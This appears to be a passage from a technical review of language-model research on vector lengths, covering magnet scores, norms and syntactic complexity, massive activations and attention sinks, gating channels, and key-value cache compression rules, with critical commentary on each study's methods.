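In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) relate the lengths of token vectors to their directions. They calculate the cosine between a given token's vector and the vector of every token in the text, then fit a line predicting each vector's length from its cosine. The given token's score is the R² of this fit, with the sign of the slope.

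Suppose a text has four tokens. The cosines of their vectors with the first token's vector are 1 (the first token with itself), 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the vectors' lengths are 18, 21, 19 and 22. Vectors that point in a direction closer to the first token's tend to be shorter, so the slope is negative, and the score is −0.70. Liu and colleagues call a token like the first one a repelling magnet. They call a token an attracting magnet if the vectors pointing its way tend to be longer.

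The researchers studied BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B on 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each, on subjects from sport to medicine. In every model except BERT, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. They therefore entered each paragraph twice in a row and measured only the second copy, whose tokens can draw on the whole paragraph through the first.

Scores as strong as ±0.7 to ±0.8 were common in every model. The researchers labelled content words 1 and function words 0, and correlated these labels with the scores in each layer. The correlation reached 0.8 in the early layers, so function words tended to have more negative scores there than content words. The correlation declined in deeper layers.

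The balance of positive and negative scores also changed with depth. In the early layers of every model, most scores were negative. This remained true through most of the layers in GPT-2 and Qwen, while in Gemma the majority switched sign more than once. By the last layers, every model except Qwen had a clear majority of one sign, which in BERT was positive.

The score is a correlation, so it doesn't show that one vector changes the length of others, which is what the magnet metaphor suggests. The same result could arise only because function words have shorter vectors that point in a different direction from those of content words. For example, if a text has two function words with the vector (18, 0) and two content words with the vector (0, 22), each function word has a score of −1 and each content word a score of 1. The early-layer result may therefore be another sign that function words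 have short vectors, which fits the lengths at BERT's sixth layer. The paper doesn't report average lengths by word class, which would settle this, and it doesn't control for frequency.

As with the correlations on the Brown corpus, a strong score in BERT could rest on length differences of a few percent.

### Removing the strongest vectors from BERT

Liu and colleagues then tested whether these tokens matter to BERT's performance. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to label each word's part of speech and another to classify sentiment. They set to zero the vectors of tokens with scores below −0.5 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the late layers. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

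| Layer | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, high-scoring tokens | Part of speech, random tokens | Part of speech, high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 76.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 12 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 90.2 |

With no tokens removed, the reported accuracy is 91.5% for part of speech and 94.9% for sentiment. These two figures are probably swapped, since otherwise removing tokens at layer 10 would have improved part-of-speech accuracy.

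The researchers conclude that the early tokens matter for grammar and the late ones for meaning. Removing the early tokens damages the part-of-speech labels far more than removing random tokens does. However, the random tokens match the removed ones only in number. The scores also cover the markers CLS and SEP, and removing these may do disproportionate damage, as removing attention sinks does. A better comparison would be to remove random function words and leave the markers in place.

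The late result is weaker than it looks. A model that labels every word depends on every word's vector, so removing vectors at layer 10 or 11 should change at least a few labels. But accuracy was exactly 94.9% in all four cases, which suggests that hardly any tokens in the part-of-speech model scored above 0.5 in those layers, so the experiment removed almost nothing.

Setting a vector to zero removes its direction as well as its length, so the experiment can't show that length matters. Rescaling the vectors without changing their direction would test the effect of length alone. This test would be meaningful in BERT, where the next attention block receives the vectors at their recorded lengths.

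In a third copy of BERT, fine-tuned to find the answer to a question in a passage, the sign of the score depended on the task rather than word class. In the last layer, most tokens had positive scores, but answer tokens, such as those in "torn ACL", had strongly negative ones. The researchers measured this difference with a rank correlation that reaches −1 when answer tokens always have the lower score. The difference was not significant in layers 1 to 8. The correlation was −0.60 at layer 9, about −0.94 at layers 10 and 11, and −0.999 at layer 12. The most important tokens in this task are content words, but they have negative scores, as function words do in the early layers.

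### Vector length and complex sentences

Ek and Ilinykh (2023), in *Vector Norms as an Approximation of Syntactic Complexity*, asked whether vector length reflects the structure of a whole sentence. They used the same 1,000 sentences in 20 languages, which makes the languages directly comparable. Professional translators produced the translations, and experts marked the grammatical structure.

They measured complexity in two ways. The linear measure is the average distance, in words, between each word and the word it depends on. The hierarchical measure is the average number of steps from a word up to the top of the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The girl runs home", "runs" is one step from the top, "girl" and "home" are two, and "The" is three, so the average is 2.

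Ek and Ilinykh used multilingual versions of BERT (m-BERT) and RoBERTa (XLM-R). For each sentence, they recorded the average vector length over all tokens, the length of the main word's vector, and the length of the CLS vector. The table gives Pearson correlations with complexity, averaged over the 20 languages.

| Length measured | m-BERT, linear | m-BERT, hierarchical | XLM-R, linear | XLM-R, hierarchical |
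|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Main word | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CLS | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

In m-BERT, the average length of the token vectors correlates moderately strongly with complexity in every language, from 0.54 in Korean to 0.67 in Portuguese for the hierarchical measure. In XLM-R, that correlation ranges from −0.14 in Indonesian to 0.53 in Thai, and a short CLS vector is the best indicator of complexity. The two models have nearly the same architecture, so the relation seems to depend on how a model was trained. Even its sign would be unknown in advance for a new model.

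In m-BERT, the correlation for average token length is highest in roughly the first six layers, then drops and rises again in the last. In XLM-R, it peaks in the second layer and is low in the last for many languages. Ek and Ilinykh connect the m-BERT pattern with earlier findings that language models process grammar in their early layers.

A simpler explanation is sentence length, which the study doesn't control for. Long sentences usually have more complex structures, and they could also have a higher average hidden-state length for reasons unrelated to grammar. For example, suppose the hidden state of SEP has a length of 10 and that of every other token a length of 21, roughly as at layer 8 of BERT-base. If the average includes SEP, it is 19.9 for an input of 10 tokens and 20.7 for one of 40. This effect would occur only in layers where SEP's hidden state is short, but other differences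 between short and long sentences could have a similar effect. Comparing sentences with the same number of tokens would show whether any relation to grammar remains.

Ek and Ilinykh suggest using vector length to pick out complex sentences, so that experienced annotators can check them and beginners can take the rest. They leave testing this to future work. Word count is even easier to obtain than vector length, so such a test would need to compare the two.

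## Very large activations on first tokens and punctuation

Most of the hidden-state studies above used BERT, whose normalization keeps the lengths of hidden states close together. In many larger models, a few tokens have far longer hidden states than the rest, and these tokens have little to do with what the text is about. They are the first token, whatever it is, and often full stops and line breaks. Their hidden states are long because a handful of entries are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these entries massive activations and loosely defined them as entries whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median at their layer.

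| Model | Largest entry | Second largest | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token, first full stop or line break |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In each model, these values always occur in the same few dimensions. In Llama-2-7B they appear abruptly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then fade. When this model processed short sentences, at most four of about 40,000 entries were massive.

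One such entry is enough to determine a vector's length. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, the size in Llama-2-7B, and let every entry be 1 or −1. Its length is √4,096 = 64. If one entry becomes 1,000, the length becomes

√(1,000² + 4,095) ≈ 1,002

and that entry supplies 99.6% of the squared length. Doubling all the other entries now makes the vector only 0.6% longer, whereas doubling every entry of the original vector would double its length.

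The figures for real models look similar. If the two largest entries in Llama-2-7B belong to the same token, that token's vector has a length of at least 3,044. The longest vector that Gupta and colleagues recorded in this model had a length of 3,288, compared with an average of 44.

The first token develops massive activations almost regardless of which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations in that position, but they rarely did in later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Ranking tokens by the length of their activation vectors in the middle layers of these models therefore puts the first token at or near the top, even if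 it is "the".

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models use these values. At the layer where massive activations first appear, they replaced these activations with either zero or their average over 100 other texts, then ran the remaining layers. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

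| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-13B, perplexity | Llama-2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting these few entries to zero reduced both models' accuracy to about the level of guessing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm.

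The collapse shows that the model depends on a large value in those places. But the average works just as well, so the exact value that a particular text produces is unnecessary and carries almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare massive activations to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input. The largest entry in Llama-2-7B varied little across texts, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141.

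The averaging experiment didn't change the other entries in the first token's vector, so it doesn't show that the vector contains no information. However, those entries contribute almost nothing to the vector's length.

These results also suggest that deletion tests can mislead. An experimenter who sets whole hidden states to zero would find that the longest vectors matter most, and might take this as evidence that length measures importance. But deleting the first word from the text should have a much smaller effect, because the next word then becomes the first and almost always develops massive activations of its own.

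In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar zeroing test on hybrid models, where most layers use a kind of attention that needs less compute and keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. Massive activations peak just before each remaining layer of ordinary attention, and the researchers also found this pattern in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters. In six smaller hybrids, zeroing the four largest entries before each such layer cut average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6%. Like the collapse of Llama 2, this shows that the models depend on these values, but not that the values carry information about the text.

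### How an attention sink works

Models need these values partly because softmax makes attention weights sum to 1. When no token matches a head's query, low scores on every token don't switch the head off. If 100 tokens all score −5, each gets a weight of 0.01, the same as if they all scored 5. The head then adds the average of their value vectors to the hidden state, whether or not that average is useful.

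An attention sink solves this problem, much as SEP does in BERT. Suppose the sink is one of the 100 tokens and scores 2, while the rest stay at −5. Its weight is e⁷/(e⁷ + 99) = 0.917, leaving 0.083 for the others combined. If the sink's value vector is very short, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. If another token then matches the query and scores 6, it gets 98% of the weight, and the sink's share falls to 2%.

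In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer model with a single head. They trained it on strings in which each character usually depended only on the one before it. But after three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the string repeated the character that came before the trigger. At a trigger, the head attended to the character it had to copy. Everywhere else it attended to the marker at the start of the string, which had the shortest value vector. They also found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code but does almost nothing on Wikipedia text.

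Massive activations help create the sink through normalization. The vector with one entry of 1,000 has a root mean square of about 15.7. Dividing by this number turns the large entry into 63.9 and shrinks all the others to 0.064 in size. This removes nearly everything that distinguished the token from others, so all tokens with massive activations give the attention block almost the same input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between such tokens in Llama-2-7B, although their vectors had pointed in different directions before the large values appeared. The keys of these tokens are therefore nearly constant too, and training can adjust the queries of other tokens to match them.

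Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token in Llama-3-8B has a much longer hidden state than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. It attracts attention despite its short key because the angle between that key and the other tokens' queries is small. The first token would therefore rank first by hidden-state length but near the bottom by value length.

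Gu and colleagues also fed the models meaningless input and measured the share of heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, the share was 99% for natural text, 91% for random tokens and 0% for a single repeated token. In the repeated text, every copy has the same hidden state with massive activations, so attention spreads across the copies. The activations are very large even though no token is more informative than another.

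The order of events fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama.

The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, full stops and line breaks come close to this because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. This moves their vectors towards a direction that makes an early feed-forward block produce the large values.

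### One channel that controls the large values

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for massive activations to a single entry in a token's vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, these activations come from the feed-forward block of the second layer. The researchers gave the model sequences of five random tokens and looked at the vectors entering that block. In their main example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, which they call the massive activation gating channel, and its other 2,047 entries were all smaller than 2. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894.

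To test the role of dimension 894, they generated random input vectors and swapped the largest entry into that dimension. The block then produced massive activations, but it did not when they moved the largest entry to dimension 0 or 1742.

A moderate input can produce a huge output because the block multiplies two quantities that both grow with it:

output = *W*_down (SiLU(*W*_gate *h*) ⊙ *W*_up *h*), with SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

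SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly 0. Suppose one inner unit of the block has a gate weight of 2 and an up weight of 3 for the gating channel, and the other channels add nothing. An input of 1 gives SiLU(2) × 3 = 5.3. An input of 8.8 gives 17.6 × 26.4 = 465, 88 times as much. An input of −8.8 gives nearly 0, so this unit responds to large values of one sign only.

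The matrix *W*_down then multiplies each unit's result by that unit's column of weights and adds up the products. Mao and colleagues prove that, as the value *x* in any one channel grows, the output approaches *x*² times a fixed vector. For the gating channel in Llama-3.2-1B, that vector comes almost entirely from one of the 8,192 columns, and that column has a few very large entries. This explains why the massive activations always appear in the same dimensions.

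The researchers found a gating channel in all six models they examined. In the table, layers count from 1 and channels from 0.

| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Direction that triggers large values | Dominant columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 2 |
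| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 2 |

They identified each channel by finding the one that differed most between first and second tokens, but this search always returns some channel. The columns are better evidence because, in every model, at least one of the three with the largest coefficients had an absolute cosine above 0.9 with the block's actual output for first tokens.

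The effect on attention sinks is less clear. In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues overwrote the first token's value in channel 894 for ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 with the original value of 8.8, stayed near that level for every setting down to −2.5, and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. They also show that the massive activations are gone at −25.

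So a strongly negative value can weaken the sink, but the sink doesn't need a large positive one. It was as strong as before at a value of 0, which is within the range of ordinary tokens, so something else about the first token's vector must also contribute. Evenly spread attention would give 0.29 in a ten-token sentence, because the first token always attends only to itself, so 0.46 doesn't mean that the sink has vanished.

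Mao and colleagues also dispute the assumption by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged for tokens with massive activations. The cosine between SiLU's input and output was 0.97 in Llama-2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B, so the assumption fails for some models. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, because a single gating channel could be the special case in which the triggering direction lies almost entirely along one dimension.

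### Why training produces large values

The gating channel explains how a trained model produces massive activations but not why training leads to them. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that massive activations serve to dampen gradients. Gradients flow backwards through the same attention weights, so a token that many later tokens attend to collects gradients from all of them. At the first token, the gradients entering the attention block's normalization step were typically 10 to 100 times as large as at other early tokens. That step scales a gradient roughly in inverse proportion to the root mean square of the token's activation vector, so a massive activation shrinks the gradient. In the example with one entry of 1,000, the gradient passed on would be about a sixteenth of that for an ordinary vector.

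To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters, weakening the gradients through short value vectors without changing the forward calculation. The model kept substantial attention sinks, but its massive activations shrank considerably. This is good evidence that gradients are one cause of massive activations, at least in small models.

Very large activations also depend on chance and training settings. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, and their three largest dimensions do not overlap. The size of the activations depends on weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, and the model predicted text slightly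 worse. A threshold for "very long" in one model may therefore not suit another with the same architecture.

### Models without massive activations

If massive activations serve as constants for attention, a model with explicit constants shouldn't develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, so that surplus attention could go to these instead of to a token. Massive activations did not develop, and the model predicted text as well as the standard version. Adding a learned sink token to the start of each text instead did not prevent massive activations.

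Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried other changes in models with 7 billion parameters. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are across heads.

| Training set-up | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Each entry squashed separately instead of normalized | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
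| Learned gate on each head, dependent on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

All five models predict text about equally well. In the second and third rows, attention sinks persist without very large activations. In the last row, sinks become much rarer while the largest activation grows tenfold. Massive activations may help a standard model form sinks, but each can occur without the other.

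Normalization also affects first-token activations in smaller models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the length of the first token's activation vector rises from about 500 to 3,600 in GPT-2 models with layer normalization, but stays between about 300 and 500 in a version without it.

Su and colleagues found that gates strongly reduced massive activations in hybrid models but did not eliminate them, and the pattern persists in Qwen3.5, which has such gates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that removing sinks entirely lowered performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

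### Removing the effect from a length score

Ranking the remaining tokens by the length of their activation vectors requires excluding these very large values from the measurement while leaving them in the model's computation.

The simplest remedy is to exclude the first token and the delimiters from scoring, even though the first word may well be important. Adding a start-of-text marker can move the massive activations off that word so that it can be scored, but in Mixtral only some of them moved to the marker.

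A fixed list of excluded tokens can also miss some attention sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found tokens deep inside long texts whose vectors become very long only in the middle layers. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120 and 2,768 of one text had vectors of ordinary length until layer 22, then became sinks. Such tokens are usually uninformative, and they remain sinks for 2 to 22 layers. An upper limit on vector length would exclude them, but it would also exclude any important token that exceeded the limit.

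An experimenter can also keep all the tokens and drop the affected dimensions. Without its entry of 1,000, the example vector has a length of 64 again. But the experimenter has to identify those dimensions separately for each model, and dropping them discards whatever they encode about ordinary tokens. Dropping two dimensions may not be enough. The fifth-largest entry in Llama-2-7B was 157, more than three times the average length of a whole vector in that model. If it lies in a third dimension, it will still dominate the length of its token's vector.

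Using the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm only partly reduces the problem. In the example, the large entry raises the L1 norm by only 24%, from 4,096 to 5,095. But typical entries in Llama-2-7B are closer to 0.2, so 4,096 of them contribute roughly 800 to the L1 norm, while the two largest entries contribute 4,169.

Standardizing means subtracting each dimension's average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose one token in 100 has the value 1,000 in some dimension and the others have 0. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 99.5, so standardizing turns 1,000 into 9.9 and 0 into −0.1. If the other 4,095 entries in each token's vector have a size of about 1 after standardizing, the unusual token's vector has a length of 64.8 and an ordinary token's has a length of 64.0.

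Standardizing each dimension almost removes the effect, but it also discards real differences in scale. A dimension that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot, even if the small variation is mostly noise. In the dimension with the massive activation, a difference of 2 between two ordinary tokens shrinks to 0.02. The result also depends on how many first tokens the sample contains. Calculating the average and standard deviation from ordinary tokens alone preserves the differences between them, but the first token's value of 1,000 stays enormous, so that token still has to be excluded.

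## Vector length as a rule for dropping tokens

When a language model writes a text, each new token's query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The model stores these vectors in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. The size of the cache in bytes is

layers × heads × tokens × entries per key × 2 × bytes per entry

where the 2 covers keys and values. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, 32 heads, 128 entries per key and 2 bytes per entry, so each token takes up about half a megabyte. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, put the cache of a model with 70 billion parameters at about 320 GB for a text of one million tokens, far more than most graphics processors can hold.

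Their software library, KVPress, includes more than 20 methods for shrinking the cache, most of which discard the tokens that some score ranks lowest. Discarding tokens tests an importance proxy directly, because a bad ranking lowers accuracy. Ideally the score would be how much future tokens will attend to each past token, but those future tokens don't exist yet. The length of a stored vector is always available, whereas even past attention weights are often missing because FlashAttention, a widely used fast way of computing attention, never stores the full table of them.

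### Keeping the tokens with the shortest keys

In *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed that tokens with short key vectors tend to receive a lot of attention. Their rule keeps the shortest keys in each head and discards the longest, along with the corresponding values. This reverses the usual assumption that longer vectors are more important.

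The researchers describe a clear correlation but give no correlation coefficient. Instead, they measure how much attention the rule discards. For each number *m* of discarded tokens, they add up the attention weights of the tokens the rule discards and subtract the smallest total that any *m* tokens could give. They add up these differences over all *m*, so a perfect ranking scores 0. In Llama-2-7B, the score was low in most layers but high in the first two and around the twelfth. They therefore leave the first two layers uncompressed by default.

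A rule can get a low score even if it ranks most tokens badly, because attention sinks receive so much of the attention. Suppose five tokens receive 0.80, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 of the attention. Dropping them in random order scores 1.60 on average. A rule that drops the first token last but drops the other four in exactly the wrong order scores only 0.20. The short keys that Devoto and colleagues give as examples belong to the start-of-text marker and the full stop, both typical sinks.

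The accuracy tests used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma with up to 8 billion parameters. Discarding up to half of the cache left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged. The researchers also hid a fact in a long text and asked a long-context version of Llama-2-7B to find it. Accuracy was 99% with half of the cache discarded. On a similar test that required repeating a hidden passkey, accuracy was 100% with 90% of the cache discarded.

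Keeping the longest keys instead gave accuracies at or near zero, and discarding at random did much worse than the rule. Both comparisons provide limited evidence for the rule, because keeping the longest keys removes the sinks and random discarding removes them in many heads. Losing the sinks would damage the model even if the other tokens made no difference. A fairer comparison would protect the first few tokens under every rule. The 99% result is better evidence. A sink contains no information about the hidden fact, so the rule probably also kept tokens that contain some.

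### Why short keys attract attention

Lengthening a key raises its attention score when its angle to the query is below 90 degrees and lowers the score when the angle is above 90 degrees.

In *Q-Filters*, Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) found that the queries in a head share a common direction, and that in the vast majority of heads the keys point away from it. For example, the query (2, 0) has a dot product of −2 with the key (−1, 1) and −6 with the key (−3, 3), which points the same way but is three times as long. Without the division by √*d*ₕ, the shorter key would get e⁴, or about 55, times as much attention.

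Averaged over many queries, the score of a key *k* is approximately

average score ≈ κ (*k* · *u*)

where *u* is the shared direction of the queries and κ is a positive constant. If all keys made the same obtuse angle with *u*, ranking them by length would give exactly the right order. They don't, so length is only a rough substitute for *k* · *u*. Q-Filters ranks keys by *k* · *u* itself, with *u* estimated once per model from sample texts, and costs about as much to run as the length rule.

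In Llama-3.2-1B, the Q-Filters score correlated more strongly with actual attention than key length did in most heads. Godey and colleagues also tested both on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks on long texts, using Llama-3.1-70B with the cache cut to an eighth of its full size. Q-Filters averaged 56.1 and key length averaged 31.3.

This doesn't explain sinks such as the first token in Llama-3-8B, whose key is short but points towards the queries. Devoto and colleagues found that the start marker's key has a few large entries while the rest are near zero. Zeroing those large entries changed the attention pattern considerably, but zeroing random entries did not. This also suggests that direction matters more than length.

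Some newer models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, normalize queries and keys before taking the dot product. This should remove most of the differences in key length, as layer normalization does for hidden states, and leave little basis for choosing which tokens to drop by length. Even Q-Filters failed in early tests on OLMo 2, and its developers attribute the failure to this normalization.

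### Multiplying attention by value length

Key length stands in for attention, so it doesn't take into account what a token contributes once it is attended to. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, add the missing factor by scoring each token as

attention received × ‖*v*‖₁

where ‖*v*‖₁ is the L1 norm of its value vector. They took the attention part from two existing methods. H2O adds up all the attention a token has received so far, and Scissorhands counts only attention from recent tokens. The tests covered two models with 7 billion parameters on the 16 English tasks of LongBench, which include question answering, summaries and code. Each method kept half of the cache. The table shows the average of the published task scores and, in brackets, the number of tasks on which adding value length helped.

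| Ranking | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 32.7 | 31.8 |
| H2O | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| H2O × value length | 32.2 (12) | 31.5 (12) |
| Scissorhands | 31.7 | 29.7 |
| Scissorhands × value length | 32.4 (13) | 31.3 (14) |

Discarding half of the cache costs one or two points, and multiplying by value length recovers between about half and four fifths of that.

However, value length may not account for the whole gain. Sinks have value vectors close to zero, so ranking tokens by the product would discard them. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues always keep the first 20 tokens in Llama 2 and the first 40 in Vicuna, but they don't protect these tokens in the attention-only versions. Those versions probably keep the sinks because of their high attention, but they may lose other opening tokens, which can include the instructions for the task. Protecting the same tokens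 in both versions would show how much of the gain comes from value length.

The choice of norm made little difference. On four question-answering tasks, the average score was 28.00 with the L1 norm, 27.70 with the L2 norm and 27.71 with the largest single entry. Nearly all of the L1 norm's lead over the L2 norm came from one task.

Later researchers disagree about whether token scores should include value length. *SelKV* (2026) accepts the argument that attention alone is incomplete, and *DepthKV* (2026) defines scores with and without value length. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that value lengths differ by a factor of up to about 100. It tests scores that include them but ultimately uses attention alone, which it considers simple and reliable.

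Expected Attention keeps value length but replaces past attention with a prediction. It treats future queries as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which gives an exact formula for a key's expected weight before the weights are scaled to sum to 1:

E[exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*ₕ)] = exp(μ · *k* / √*d*ₕ + *k*ᵀΣ*k* / 2*d*ₕ)

The first term resembles the Q-Filters score and falls as a key pointing away from the queries gets longer. The second rises with the square of the key's length. Suppose the terms are −2 and 0.5, which add up to −1.5. Doubling the key's length makes them −4 and 2, and the sum falls to −2. Doubling it again makes them −8 and 8, and the sum rises to 0. So under this model, a longer key doesn't always receive less attention, even among keys that point in the same direction.

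The final score is (*â* + ε)‖*v*‖, where *â* is the predicted attention weight, ‖*v*‖ is the length of the value vector, and ε is 0.02 in nearly all of the tests. Because ε is much larger than most attention weights, a typical token's score is more sensitive to value length than to predicted attention. In a text of 4,000 tokens, for example, the average attention weight is 0.00025. Doubling a typical token's predicted attention therefore raises its score by only 1.2%, while making its value vector 2% longer raises the score by 2%.

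### Clipped activations in Mamba

State space models such as Mamba have no attention weights, keys or values. They pass information along in a state of fixed size, which they update token by token. Discarding tokens partway through the layers still saves computation. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Token Reduction for State Space Models*, score a token from the output *y* of a layer's state space block, which has *D* entries:

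*S* = (1/*D*) Σ max(0, *y*_d)

Clipping replaces negative entries with 0. The vector (3, −3, 1, −1) has a clipped sum of 4, an L1 norm of 8 and a plain sum of 0. For any vector, the clipped sum is the average of the L1 norm and the plain sum, so it tends to rank tokens with mostly positive entries higher than the L1 norm does.

The researchers compared the scores while cutting computation by 20%, using average accuracy on six tests of language understanding. On Mamba-2-2.7B, accuracy was 58.7% with the clipped sum, 58.6% with the L1 norm and 58.5% with the plain sum. On Mamba-2.8B, it was 57.6% with the clipped sum, 57.5% with the L2 norm, 56.8% with the L1 norm and 40.7% with the plain sum. The clipped sum did not improve perplexity over the L1 norm on either model.

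Zhan and colleagues conclude that the clipped sum is consistently better. They argue that state space models have many channels, which allow a finer analysis than the single attention table of a transformer head. This is a reason to combine all the channels, which the norms also do, but it doesn't explain why negative entries should be ignored. The clipped sum's leads of 0.1 points over the best norm are too small to show that clipping helps. The results do show that adding up signed entries can fail badly, probably because large positive and negative entries cancel.

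The design also limits how much the score can matter, because the score only divides the tokens into a more important and a less important half. The method then discards or merges the tokens in the less important half that most closely resemble a token in the other half. Two scores that produce similar halves will therefore give similar results.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Key length does poorly in recent comparisons. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering. *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared six published methods with three trivial ones: random discarding, key length, and keeping only the first and most recent tokens. The table gives percentage scores from these studies and from *Expected Attention*.

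| Test | Cache kept | Key length | First and recent tokens | Best method | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (Liu and colleagues) | 512 tokens | 21 | 59 | 78 (SnapKV) | 81 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen-R1-7B (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou) | 1/12 | 12 | 41 | 49 (Expected Attention) | 57 |
| Finding facts, Qwen2.5-7B (Luo and colleagues) | 1/10 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 66.3 (KeyDiff) | 99.3 |

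In all three rows, the key-length rule does worse than a rule that uses only the tokens' positions. These are severe cuts, but in the second study, which shares its lead author with the original proposal, key length was also the worst of four methods when half of the cache remained. Liu and colleagues call key length arguably the lowest-performing strategy and found that it lost more attention than the other three methods they checked, which undermines the rationale that short keys identify the tokens with high attention. On Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, no single method was always best, and key length was sometimes competitive.

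Luo and colleagues compared the methods in 36 combinations of model, task type and cache size. Key length was the best of the three trivial methods in only eight of these, while keeping the first and most recent tokens was best in 27. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to key length if Luo and colleagues also compressed the first two layers, which the original method does not compress. But Godey and colleagues left those layers uncompressed in a fact-finding test, and Q-Filters still did better than key length.

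KeyDiff, the winner in the last row, also uses only the keys, but it ranks them by direction, keeping those with the lowest cosine similarity to the average key. In repetitive text, most keys point roughly the same way, so the keys of an unusual sentence stand out. This favours KeyDiff on RULER, whose filler text is very repetitive. On the more natural texts of LongBench, KeyDiff still beat the trivial methods on two of three models, but other methods matched or beat it.

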